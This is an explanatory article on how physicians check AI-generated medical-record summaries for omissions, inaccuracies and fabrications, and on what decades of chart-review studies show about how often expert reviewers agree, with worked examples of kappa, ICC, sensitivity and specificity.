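# Evaluating the faithfulness of AI summaries when expert reviewers disagree

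## What it means to check a summary for omissions and fabrications

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can condense the notes in a patient's medical record into a page or a paragraph. The summary is faithful to the extent that it includes what matters in the notes and adds nothing they don't support. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by giving a physician both texts and asking what is missing, wrong or invented. Physicians often disagree about the same record and summary, so a model's measured error rate depends partly on who reviewed its summaries.

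The summaries are already routine in American medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. Many hospitals get the feature from the company that supplies their record software. Epic, the largest of these companies, has 43.7% of the acute-care market, and more than 300 health systems use its AI summaries for clinicians and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic says physicians open one of its summary features more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 level (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*). In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals had generative AI of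 any kind in their record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

### One record and one summary

Take an invented patient. Here is her record, far shorter than a real one:

> A 71-year-old woman arrived on 3 March with fever and cough, and a chest X-ray showed pneumonia. She is allergic to penicillin, which gives her a rash. She received levofloxacin by drip for two days and then as tablets, with the last dose on 9 March. A CT scan showed an 8 mm nodule in her right lung, and the radiologist advised a repeat scan in three months. She slept badly on the second night. She continues to take apixaban 5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation. She went home on 7 March.

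And here is an AI summary of it:

> A 71-year-old woman with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy received levofloxacin by drip, then tablets, with the last dose on 9 March. She takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation. She went home on 7 March and has a cardiology appointment on 20 March.

The summary leaves out the nodule and the repeat scan, which is an omission. An omission is relevant information that is in the source but missing from the summary. The summary also gives half the correct dose of apixaban, a blood thinner. This is an inaccuracy, a statement that has a basis in the source but reports it wrongly. The cardiology appointment has no basis in the record, so it is a fabrication, which many studies would call a hallucination or a confabulation.

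The summary also leaves out the bad night, but hardly any physician would mark that as an omission, because it makes no difference to whoever treats the patient next. Reviewers therefore have to judge importance when they mark omissions, whereas they can tell that the cardiology appointment was fabricated just by searching the record.

The two errors also require different reading. To catch the false appointment, a reviewer looks in the record for support for each statement in the summary. To catch the missing nodule, the reviewer has to go through the record and decide whether each item matters and whether the summary includes it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians do both, sentence by sentence, for 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations.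 Two clinicians checked each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. When the two clinicians disagreed, a senior colleague with over 20 years of experience decided, a step called adjudication. The notes held 12,999 sentences and the transcripts 49,590, so the search for omissions covered nearly four times as many sentences.

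Checking a summary against its record is slow even when the record is small. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), clinicians took a median of seven minutes, and at most 20, to read and absorb a simulated record of ten primary care contacts.

Real errors are also harder to classify than the invented ones. According to one of the GPT-4 summaries that Shemtob's team collected, a doctor had raised the dose of a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The reviewer labelled this a hallucination because the recorded reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worsening. Since the increase itself was real, another reviewer could fairly have called the error an inaccuracy, and researchers draw the line between the two in different places.

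### Why physicians still do the checking

Automatic scores such as ROUGE and BLEU take less work than manual review. They compare a summary's wording with that of an expert-written text, but Asgari and colleagues object that surface similarity misses clinical meaning. In the apixaban error, for example, one wrong number halves the patient's dose but would barely change a score based on shared words.

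A language model can also act as the judge. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, call expert review the gold standard but consider it too slow and expensive for routine checks, so they built a jury of ten models that votes on whether a summary contains particular facts. Physicians still had to choose three facts for each patient, and the researchers tested the jury against the verdicts of a panel of seven physicians. The jury also cannot detect the omission of a fact that no physician listed. If the list for the invented patient had contained only the pneumonia, the allergy and the apixaban, the jury would not have flagged the missing nodule.

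In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4 summary tool inside Epic's software at UC San Diego. They note that the physician is responsible for verifying such a summary and would be liable for acting on wrong information in it.

The ten physicians in that trial commented in free text on 147 summaries. The researchers counted 46 remarks about missing information and only five about hallucinated or erroneous information. One of the five was about a summary that listed a patient's heart valve narrowing as moderate when the cardiologist had described it as severe. Kahl's team also points out that missing information is harder to detect, so the true gap may be wider than 46 to five. These counts don't show how current models would perform, because the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023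 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (units of text, mostly a little shorter than a word), so some of a patient's notes never reached the model.

### A hospital pilot

A pilot at Stanford Health Care, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, tested AI summaries in daily hospital work. From August 1 to October 11, 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a new draft summary for each of their patients every morning. The drafts came from MedAgentBrief, a tool Stanford researchers had built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians could edit or ignore them, and they used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges. They filled in an error-reporting form for 100 summaries. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that they found omissions in 25% of these, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

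Each percentage is the share of the 100 summaries in which a physician reported that kind of error. These summaries were not a random sample. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use, so summaries too poor to use may be under-represented.

The physicians also used "omission" loosely. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' breakdown of what they meant. Some found no discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, and some thought the draft conveyed too little of the doctors' uncertainty about the diagnosis. Others complained that the draft mentioned details without enough emphasis. Those details are not omissions in the sense given above, so excluding them would lower the 25% figure by an unknown amount.

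The physicians also judged what harm each draft could do if nobody edited it. They saw no potential for harm in 88, potential for mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in one. (Stanford's news item has 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110.)

The only moderate rating went to a draft that described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The physician thought this omission likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later reviewed the case and found no risk. They disagreed with the physician about the consequences of the omission, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that they disputed what was missing.

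Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its record vendor. The tool's developers now plan a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

### Chart review, the older form of the task

Physicians were making judgements of this kind long before AI-generated text existed. In chart review, a clinician reads a patient's record after the fact and decides what happened or how good the care was. For example, the clinician may judge whether a death was preventable, or whether the patient suffered an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by medical care rather than the underlying disease. Hospitals review charts after complaints and unexpected deaths, lawyers commission reviews in malpractice cases, and researchers use them to estimate how often care harms patients. Reviewers may rely on their expert judgement, which is called implicit review, or apply fixed written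 criteria, which is called explicit review.

Chart review has the same structure as summary checking. In both, an expert reads a long document and decides whether something went wrong, with no laboratory test to confirm the answer. The match is closest for omissions, because identifying one depends on what the expert thinks is important. A fabrication should be easier to settle, at least in principle, since a second reader can check the record. Chart review studies have also measured how far physicians agree for decades, and evaluators of AI summaries now use the same statistics.

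### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), which bears the name of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual rate of finding errors but handed out the verdicts at random. Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 summaries:

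| | B finds an error | B finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A finds no error | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 80 of the 100 summaries, so pₒ is 0.80. Each finds an error in half of the summaries. By chance, they would both find one in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both find none in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50. That gives κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the physicians achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement at chance level. If errors were rare, the same 80% agreement would give a lower κ.

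It helps to check whose agreement a κ describes. Kahl and colleagues report a κ of 0.64 for two informatics specialists who sorted physicians' comments about AI summaries into categories. This could be mistaken for agreement among the physicians, but the trial did not measure how far two physicians would have agreed about the same summary.

The form of κ given here suits yes-or-no verdicts, but many studies ask for scores. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, for instance, clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which of each pair a physician had written. For scores like these, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the summaries. An ICC of 0.75 means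 that three quarters of the variation comes from the summaries and the rest comes from the reviewers, some of whom are stricter than others or inconsistent from one summary to the next.

An ICC can measure the reliability of a single reviewer's score or of a panel's mean score. The panel's ICC is normally higher because individual reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports the panel ICC for 15 surgeons who rated summaries from a small language model. It was moderate in most domains, but the uncertainty was large, and the 95% confidence interval for completeness extended down to 0.25.

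### Agreeing and being right

Both κ and the ICC measure reliability, which is how much reviewers agree with one another. Validity is whether the reviewers are right. To test it, a researcher needs a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the truth.

Given such a standard, two numbers measure a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of error-free items that the reviewer passes. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries contain an error. A reviewer who flags 32 of those 40 has a sensitivity of 80%. If the same reviewer passes 54 of the 60 error-free summaries, the specificity is 90%.

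Reviewers can be reliable without being valid, because they can agree and still be wrong. If two physicians both skim past the CT result in the invented record, both will pass the summary on that point. In the Stanford pilot, for example, more than 65% of the clinicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary, as TechTarget reports. The software's time logs showed a saving of about three minutes at best, too little to distinguish from chance.

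Disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. In the example of the 100 summaries, the two physicians disagreed on 20. If every summary either contains an error or does not, one of them was wrong each time, so at least 20 of their 200 verdicts were wrong and their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. It could be as low as 10%, because they could both have been wrong on the 80 summaries where they agreed.

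## How often physicians agree when they review the same chart

Most of the evidence on how far physicians agree about a chart comes from studies of adverse events. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) estimated how often hospital care injured patients in New York State and how often negligence was the cause. For this project, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, they used a two-stage procedure to review 30,121 records of admissions from 1984. Researchers in many other countries have since adopted the procedure.

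Trained nurses and medical-records analysts first compared each record with a list of warning signs and flagged about a quarter of the records. Two physicians then independently read each flagged record and rated, on a scale up to 6, how confident they were that medical care had injured the patient. An average of 4 or more counted as an adverse event. The physicians also judged whether the care had been negligent, meaning below the standard expected of physicians in their community. When they disagreed about an adverse event, a supervising physician reviewed the case and settled it. The final estimate was that 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event and that negligence caused 27.6% of those events.

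To test whether the verdicts were repeatable, a second team reviewed every flagged record at two of the hospitals. The two teams agreed on whether an adverse event had occurred in 89% of cases (κ = 0.61). They agreed on negligence in 93% of cases, but κ was only 0.24.

Negligence had the higher percentage agreement but the lower κ because it was rare. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ), was 0.72 for adverse events and 0.91 for negligence. Two reviewers would agree that often if each judged about one record in 20, chosen at random, to show negligence. Most of the 93% was therefore agreement that there had been no negligence. If the two rounds of review found negligence equally often, the figures imply that they agreed on only about one in six of the records in which either round found it. The same calculation gives about half for adverse events.

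### A faster method

The Harvard method takes a lot of staff time. According to Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 as a more efficient alternative. A trigger is a clue in the record, such as a particular laboratory result or drug, that often accompanies an injury. Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement of patient safety*, describe how the two methods differ:

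| | Harvard method | Global Trigger Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Estimating national injury rates | Tracking the rate in one hospital over time |
| First stage | Nurses apply 16 to 18 broad criteria, with no time limit | Nurses or pharmacists look for 47 to 55 mostly narrow triggers, for at most 20 minutes per record |
| Second stage | One or two physicians review the record in detail, with 27 leading questions | Usually one physician confirms or dismisses what the first reviewers found |
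| What counts as an adverse event | An injury from care that prolongs the stay or leads to disability or death | An injury from care that needs extra monitoring, treatment or hospitalisation, or leads to death |
| Preventability | Rated on a six-point scale | Not part of the original tool |

Both methods use a fixed list to find suspicious records but leave the verdict to expert judgement, so they are forms of implicit review.

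Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues collected 25 studies that measured agreement between reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool or the Harvard method, and pooled the κ values from 24 of them. For whether an adverse event had occurred, the pooled κ was 0.65 with the Global Trigger Tool and 0.55 with the Harvard method. For whether an event was preventable, it was 0.48, based only on the Harvard studies. By a widely used convention, κ from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

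The individual results behind these averages varied widely, from 0.34 to 0.89 in studies of the Global Trigger Tool and from 0.19 to 0.76 in those that rated preventability. The averages may also overstate agreement somewhat, since researchers who find poor agreement may be less likely to publish it. It is also unclear whether the Global Trigger Tool is the more reliable method. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, and the Harvard studies used as many as 127 reviewers, while the Global Trigger Tool studies used at most 20.

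### Strict and lenient reviewers

A pooled κ does not show what reviewers disagreed about or which reviewers caused the disagreements. The most informative source on both is *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio, Weaver and colleagues, 1996), which analyzed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians at 51 New York hospitals. The physicians worked independently, using guidelines, on records that a first reader had flagged. In 971 cases (12.9%), the two physicians were in extreme disagreement about whether an adverse event had occurred. Both found one in only 757 cases (10%).

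Physicians disagreed partly because some were much readier than others to see an adverse event. The share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of one ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%, even after Localio and colleagues standardised the rates against the whole sample. This more than fourfold difference would matter a great deal to anyone estimating a rate from one physician's reviews.

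Agreement also varied by type of event. Physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about events they attributed to a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. A wound infection usually leaves evidence in the notes that both reviewers can see. To find a missed diagnosis, a reviewer has to notice that something is absent and decide that it should have been there. Checking a summary for omissions requires much the same judgment.

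Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, June 2002) measured agreement between chart reviewers on 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Three sets of reviewers each went through all 500, and κ between sets was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones. The US Institute of Medicine had relied on this kind of review to estimate deaths from medical errors in a 2000 report.

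The estimated rates of adverse events and negligence also changed substantially with the rule for combining the reviews. A researcher who counts an event only when every reviewer is confident of it will report a lower rate than one who accepts a single reviewer's suspicion. Similarly, in the previous section's invented table of 100 summaries, the same verdicts give 40 summaries with an error if both physicians must find it and 60 if one is enough.

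### From "did it happen" to "was it preventable"

The gap that Brennan's and Thomas's teams found between agreement on adverse events and agreement on negligence also appears when reviewers rate preventability. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) provides an unusually clean test, because the same Dutch hospital committee judged the same deaths twice. The committee of nine specialists re-reviewed 50 records it had first reviewed between 2013 and 2015, without seeing its earlier verdicts. One member studied each record and presented it, and the group then decided together.

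The committee found 25 adverse events in the first round and 28 in the second, including 22 that it found both times. Its judgments of whether an event had occurred matched in 82% of records, with a κ of 0.64. Agreement on preventability was lower, with a κ of 0.32. Of the 23 events compared, the committee called 17 potentially preventable in the first round but only 11 in the second. In the 19 records that a different member presented the second time, κ was 0.66 for whether an event had occurred and 0.03 for whether it was preventable.

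| Study | κ for "did an adverse event occur?" | κ for the further judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.24 (negligent) |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.40–0.41 | 0.19–0.23 (negligent) |
| Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues, Harvard method, pooled | 0.55 | 0.48 (preventable) |
| Klein and colleagues, all records | 0.64 | 0.32 (preventable) |
| Klein and colleagues, different presenter | 0.66 | 0.03 (preventable) |

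Every row shows a drop, but its size is much less certain. The 0.03 comes from so few events that its confidence interval reaches 0.55, and the difference in the pooled data is small. Rarity also lowers the κ for negligence, as the Harvard figures show.

Still, there is good reason to expect lower agreement on preventability. The Dutch committee called an event preventable if, in hindsight, certain measures could have averted it. To apply that definition, a reviewer has to imagine how the patient would have fared with different care, which the record cannot show. Klein and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of a clear definition of preventability, and note that the international literature lacks one too. Published estimates of the preventable share are correspondingly far apart. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* gives a range of 6% to 83%, though some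 of that spread must come from real differences between hospitals and patients.

### Small panels agree more, at least with themselves

In the 2016 review, agreement was highest in studies with at most five reviewers, where the pooled κ was 0.80. The pooled κ was 0.52 in studies with six to 20 reviewers and 0.54 in those with more than 20. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues used 20 studies for this comparison and adjusted for how common adverse events were in each.

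Training, by contrast, made no detectable difference to agreement. The pooled κ was 0.53 where reviewers had trained for less than a day, 0.56 after one day and 0.57 after more than a day. The small panels had trained for a median of only six hours, against 16 hours in the panels of six to 20. These results are weak evidence that training is useless, because only 13 studies reported its length and the confidence interval for one day of training ran from 0.25 to 0.87. The length of training is also a poor measure of what reviewers learned.

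The evidence is mixed on whether experience improves agreement. Localio and colleagues found that physicians who had reviewed more records tended to agree more. In the 2016 review, the studies with the fewest records per reviewer had the highest κ (0.71), although that difference could have been due to chance.

Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest that small panels agree more because their members work more closely together and come to share a view of what counts as harm. If so, part of the agreement is specific to the group, and outsiders may judge the same charts differently. Mevik, Griffin and colleagues tested something close to this at a Norwegian hospital trust in *Is inter-rater reliability of Global Trigger Tool results altered*. Three teams, each of two nurses and a physician, reviewed the same 120 records. κ for the presence of an adverse event was 0.64 when two teams had at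 least one nurse in common and 0.47 when they had no members in common.

With only 120 records, the confidence intervals for those two values overlap heavily. The events the teams identified are more informative. Together, the teams found 34 different adverse events, but no team found more than 23. One team found six events involving medication, and the team that shared no members with it reported none of them. All the reviewers worked for the same trust, had gone through the same training and had at least two years' experience with the tool.

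In a much larger Dutch study, separate pairs of physicians agreed poorly about the same records, even after the physicians in each pair had discussed their disagreements. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, had two physicians independently review each of 4,272 records. Before any discussion, κ within these pairs was 0.64. Physicians who disagreed then tried to reach a consensus, and a third reviewer decided if they could not. A second pair of physicians repeated the whole process for 119 of the records. The κ between the two pairs' final verdicts was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45.

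So discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but no more with anyone else. It did help in another way, because a second reader can catch things the first has missed. In a 2008 abstract of the same work, Zegers and colleagues report that the two physicians separately found 592 and 621 adverse events, and that the total after discussion was 663.

The Maastricht committee discussed every case and reached a κ of 0.64, but this measures the committee's agreement with itself, since the same committee reviewed the cases both times. Klein and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Hofer and colleagues, in which different pairs of reviewers discussed their cases and κ rose only from 0.36 to 0.40.

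A high κ among three colleagues from one department who review AI summaries is evidence that they judge consistently, but much weaker evidence that three physicians elsewhere would find the same error rate.

### Better agreement in an emergency department

Some results are more encouraging. In *Can medical record reviewers reliably identify errors and adverse events* (2016), 13 emergency physicians on a hospital's quality committee independently reviewed each case and rated it on an eight-point scale. The ICC was 0.52 for the presence and severity of adverse events, 0.67 for both coordination of care and quality of medical judgement, and 0.72 for the degree of medical error.

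Unlike in the Dutch and Harvard data, these physicians agreed more about whether colleagues had made an error than about whether the patient had been harmed. This makes it hard to argue that judgements about the quality of care are inherently unreliable.

The conditions favoured agreement, though. All 13 reviewers were board-certified in the same specialty, had trained on the same rating tool and were judging care in a single department. A computer selected the cases by explicit rules, such as a patient's return within 72 hours or a transfer to intensive care soon after admission. The scale allowed for degrees of error, so a slight difference between two physicians did not count as complete disagreement. If the coefficients describe the mean score of all 13, a single physician's ratings would have been less reliable.

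### Checklists against judgement

If expert judgement causes the disagreement, fixed criteria might reduce it. Zegers and colleagues recommend detailed checklists for particular departments or groups of patients, but a checklist may not measure the same thing as a physician's judgement.

In *Discrepancies between explicit and implicit review*, Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) compared nurses' chart reviews, which used explicit criteria, with physicians' reviews, which relied on their own judgement. The charts came from 1,025 patients aged 65 or over at 42 hospitals in California and Connecticut. Agreement between nurses and physicians on whether a complication had occurred was κ = 0.59 for medical patients and 0.36 for surgical patients. Agreement on whether there had been a problem with the quality of care was 0.13 for medical patients and 0.00, no better than chance, for surgical patients.

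The physicians' comments suggest that they had often seen the same facts as the nurses but given them less weight. When they disagreed with the nurses about complications, physicians wrote that the problem was insignificant, belonged to a related diagnosis or had been present on admission. When they disagreed about quality, physicians wrote that the problem was unavoidable, had done no harm or was a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care. Weingart and colleagues conclude that physicians may not regard a fault as substandard care if it is common in every hospital.

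The comparison is flawed because the reviewers differed in profession as well as method. Physicians using the nurses' checklist might have agreed with the nurses more. But the comments point to a problem that a shared checklist would not solve. A checklist makes reviewers consistent by specifying in advance what matters, and an expert may reasonably disagree with what is on it. If a checklist for the invented pneumonia patient listed every symptom in her record, reviewers could agree perfectly that the summary had omitted her bad night, and most physicians would still say the omission was correct.

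### Checking reviewers against known incidents

All these studies compare reviewers with other reviewers. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues looked for studies that tested either method against an independent source, such as autopsies, clinical registries or direct observation of care. They found none, and called this alarming given that chart review is regarded as the gold standard.

For this reason, more recent accuracy figures need careful interpretation. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of such tools. They report an average sensitivity of 86.6% and specificity of 68.2% for the Global Trigger Tool, and two thirds of the studies gave no predictive values. Their figures for the Harvard method include a sensitivity of 89% from the original New York study. But Brennan's team got that number by having a supervisor rescreen some of the records and treating the supervisor's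 verdict as the truth, so it measures how well one reader of the chart matched another.

van Melle, Zwart and colleagues (2018), in *Validity and reliability of a medical record review method*, came closer to an objective check. They were interested in safety incidents that arise when patients move between a general practitioner and a hospital, and they linked the records from both sides for 301 patients in Utrecht. Six clinicians (three general practitioners, two cardiologists and a gastroenterologist) took half a day of training and reviewed about 50 records each.

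The researchers also had final-year medical students search the records for three kinds of incident that they could identify by following a step-by-step protocol:

- a missing or late letter from the hospital to the general practitioner
- a test that both sides had performed unnecessarily
- a change of prescription in hospital that nobody had passed on.

The students found 194 such incidents. The clinicians, whose training and forms had covered all three kinds, found 43 of them, a sensitivity of 22%. The best of the six clinicians found 47% of the incidents in the records they reviewed, and the worst found 3%.

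Two clinicians independently reviewed 30 of the records. The first reported an incident in seven records and the second in three, with no overlap. They agreed on the other 20 (67%), slightly less than the 71% expected by chance, so κ was negative (−0.15). The incident rate among these 30 records is 33% if one clinician's report is enough and zero if both must agree.

This is the lowest agreement of the studies discussed here, far below the 0.26 that Forster and colleagues obtained in a comparable study of patients who had fared badly after discharge. Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design, because the clinicians came from different specialties and met only once as a group to reflect on their reviews. The students' list was also imperfect, because some letters may have gone missing when the researchers extracted the data.

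The clinicians left out some incidents on purpose, and in discussion they tended to describe small failings as minor imperfections rather than incidents. Five of the six agreed with a statement that not all flaws in the transfer of care are safety incidents. The sixth, who did not agree, reported 28 incidents, while none of the others reported more than ten. Of the incidents the clinicians reported, 92% met the researchers' definition. The clinicians were applying a higher threshold than the protocol's, and the threshold differed from one clinician to the next.

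The same thing could easily happen with AI summaries. A physician who reports no omissions may have reviewed a complete summary, overlooked a missing item, or noticed one and thought it too trivial to report. These possibilities call for different remedies, and a count of reported errors alone cannot distinguish them.

### How far the comparison with summaries goes

A physician can check a summary for fabrications by searching the record. A chart reviewer usually has to infer whether medical care caused an injury, because patients deteriorate for many reasons and the notes seldom identify the cause. Reviewers looking for fabrications should therefore be able to exceed the κ of 0.55 from the Harvard studies.

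The comparison with summaries is closer for omissions. In a 2007 conference abstract, *The reliability of adverse events determination with patient record review*, Zegers, de Bruyne and colleagues gave two explanations for why their physicians disagreed. One was that the records were sometimes incomplete. This matters less for a summary, which only has to be faithful to the record. The other was that medicine often has no agreed standard of good care, especially for patients with several complex diseases. Physicians can also disagree about which of such a patient's many diagnoses, drugs and test results the next doctor needs, and therefore about what a summary can leave out.

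Ratings of harm resemble judgements of preventability even more closely. To rate the harm of an omission, a physician has to predict whether a colleague would notice the gap and what that colleague would do with the flawed summary. The dispute over the antibiotics draft in the Stanford pilot was about this kind of prediction.

The two tasks also differ in how much searching they require. In the Harvard method and the Global Trigger Tool, nurses or other first readers pick out suspicious records before a physician judges them, and most of the κ values above measure agreement on the records they picked out. A physician looking for omissions in a summary usually has to search the whole record unaided, as the Utrecht clinicians did. A student following written instructions could find most of the incidents those clinicians missed, so experts can miss an answer even when it is in the text.

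## Deciding what counts as an omission or a fabrication

To mark an omission, a reviewer must judge whether the fact matters and whether the summary includes it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) calls these judgements salience and coverage, and introduces a tool that uses a separate model for each. The first model predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included in a summary, and the second checks whether the AI summary covers the highest-ranked ones.

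To test the tool, the researchers ran it on 25 hospital-stay summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed 250 sentences that the tool had flagged as missing. Both confirmed 71 of them as clinically meaningful omissions, both rejected 109, and they split on the other 70 (κ = 0.43). The tool therefore found an average of 2.8 omissions per summary if both clinicians must confirm each one, and 5.6 if one clinician is enough.

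The clinicians gave reasons for most of their rejections, mainly about importance. At least one clinician rejected each of 179 sentences, citing a lack of clinical importance for 146 and saying that 66 were already covered (some for both reasons). Clinicians seem to agree better about coverage alone. In a separate exercise, two clinicians judged how far a summary reflected each of 300 sentences from the notes, and they agreed on 81%, with a κ of 0.65. The two exercises used different summaries and different scales, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.65 is only a rough guide to how much better they agree about coverage.

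Reviewers can disagree about fabrications even though these are easier to check against the record than omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used the F1 score to measure agreement between clinicians. For two reviewers, F1 is the share of all their flags that fall on sentences both of them flagged. It was 0.85 for omissions from hospital summaries and 0.72 for omissions from notes of doctor–patient conversations. For hallucinated sentences, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. Each reviewer flagged only 2 to 32 hallucinations per dataset, so a handful of disputes could produce the low values, but the figures don't suggest that fabrications were easier to agree on.

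Reviewers can search the same source and still differ on what it supports. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022), five general practitioners checked notes of 57 mock consultations against the recordings. Most of the notes came from small language models that are now long out of date, but one note for each consultation was the doctor's own, which the reviewers did not know. In one of the doctor's notes, reviewers marked several medical conditions as incorrect because the patient had never mentioned them. A senior clinician found nothing wrong with the same note, since the doctor had inferred the conditions from what the patient did say. Listening to the recording again would not have resolved this, because the reviewers needed to know whether an inference was allowed.

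### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose one physician marks an omission and a colleague passes the same summary. The colleague may have missed the gap. The instructions may have been ambiguous, and the two physicians may have read them differently. Or both may have seen the gap and understood the instructions, but reasonably disagree about whether the missing fact matters.

More reading time or more reviewers will catch oversights, and a clearer rule will resolve ambiguity. These changes won't settle a defensible difference of opinion, so the evaluators should report it as a split.

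To tell the causes apart, evaluators need to know the reviewers' reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for this, developed outside medicine. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a summary statement against a record. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still stood by their explanation.

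The annotators did not endorse 11% of their own explanations. Agreement on the labels, on a scale similar to κ, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed the labels that annotators no longer endorsed, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. But even the strictest filter left an average of 1.28 labels per pair, so some pairs still had more than one label. The researchers had picked pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so this figure is weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary material.

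One pair of sentences shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a defensible view. The first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the pair a contradiction and later withdrew the label as an error, but two colleagues thought the explanation for it made sense.

Evaluators of AI summaries could use the same procedure. A reviewer who passed a summary would read a colleague's anonymized reason for marking an omission and say whether it was convincing. A reviewer who had overlooked the missing fact would probably say so. Unlike the Dutch physicians who discussed their disagreements about adverse events, the reviewers would be under no pressure to reach a joint verdict.

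### Two medication cases from Ghent

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) has the best examples of ambiguous rules. In this study, Flemish clinicians checked summaries of 30 synthetic discharge letters item by item and agreed least about the medication section.

In one letter, vitamin D was on the list of drugs the patient was taking on admission but not on the discharge list. GPT-4o labelled it "unchanged". Some reviewers called this a hallucination because the discharge list had no entry to support it.

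The reviewers who accepted the label also had a reasonable argument, since doctors may leave a routine supplement off a discharge list when nothing about it has changed. But its absence could equally mean that somebody stopped the vitamin D or that the doctor forgot to list it. All the reviewers could see the same two lists, so more reading time would not have helped. They needed a rule about what to conclude when a discharge list does not mention a drug.

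Such a rule could change the results considerably. Reviewers reported a hallucination in 7.8% of their answers about medication and 3.1% of their answers about content overall. Most of the medication hallucinations were about whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, and few were about the drug itself.

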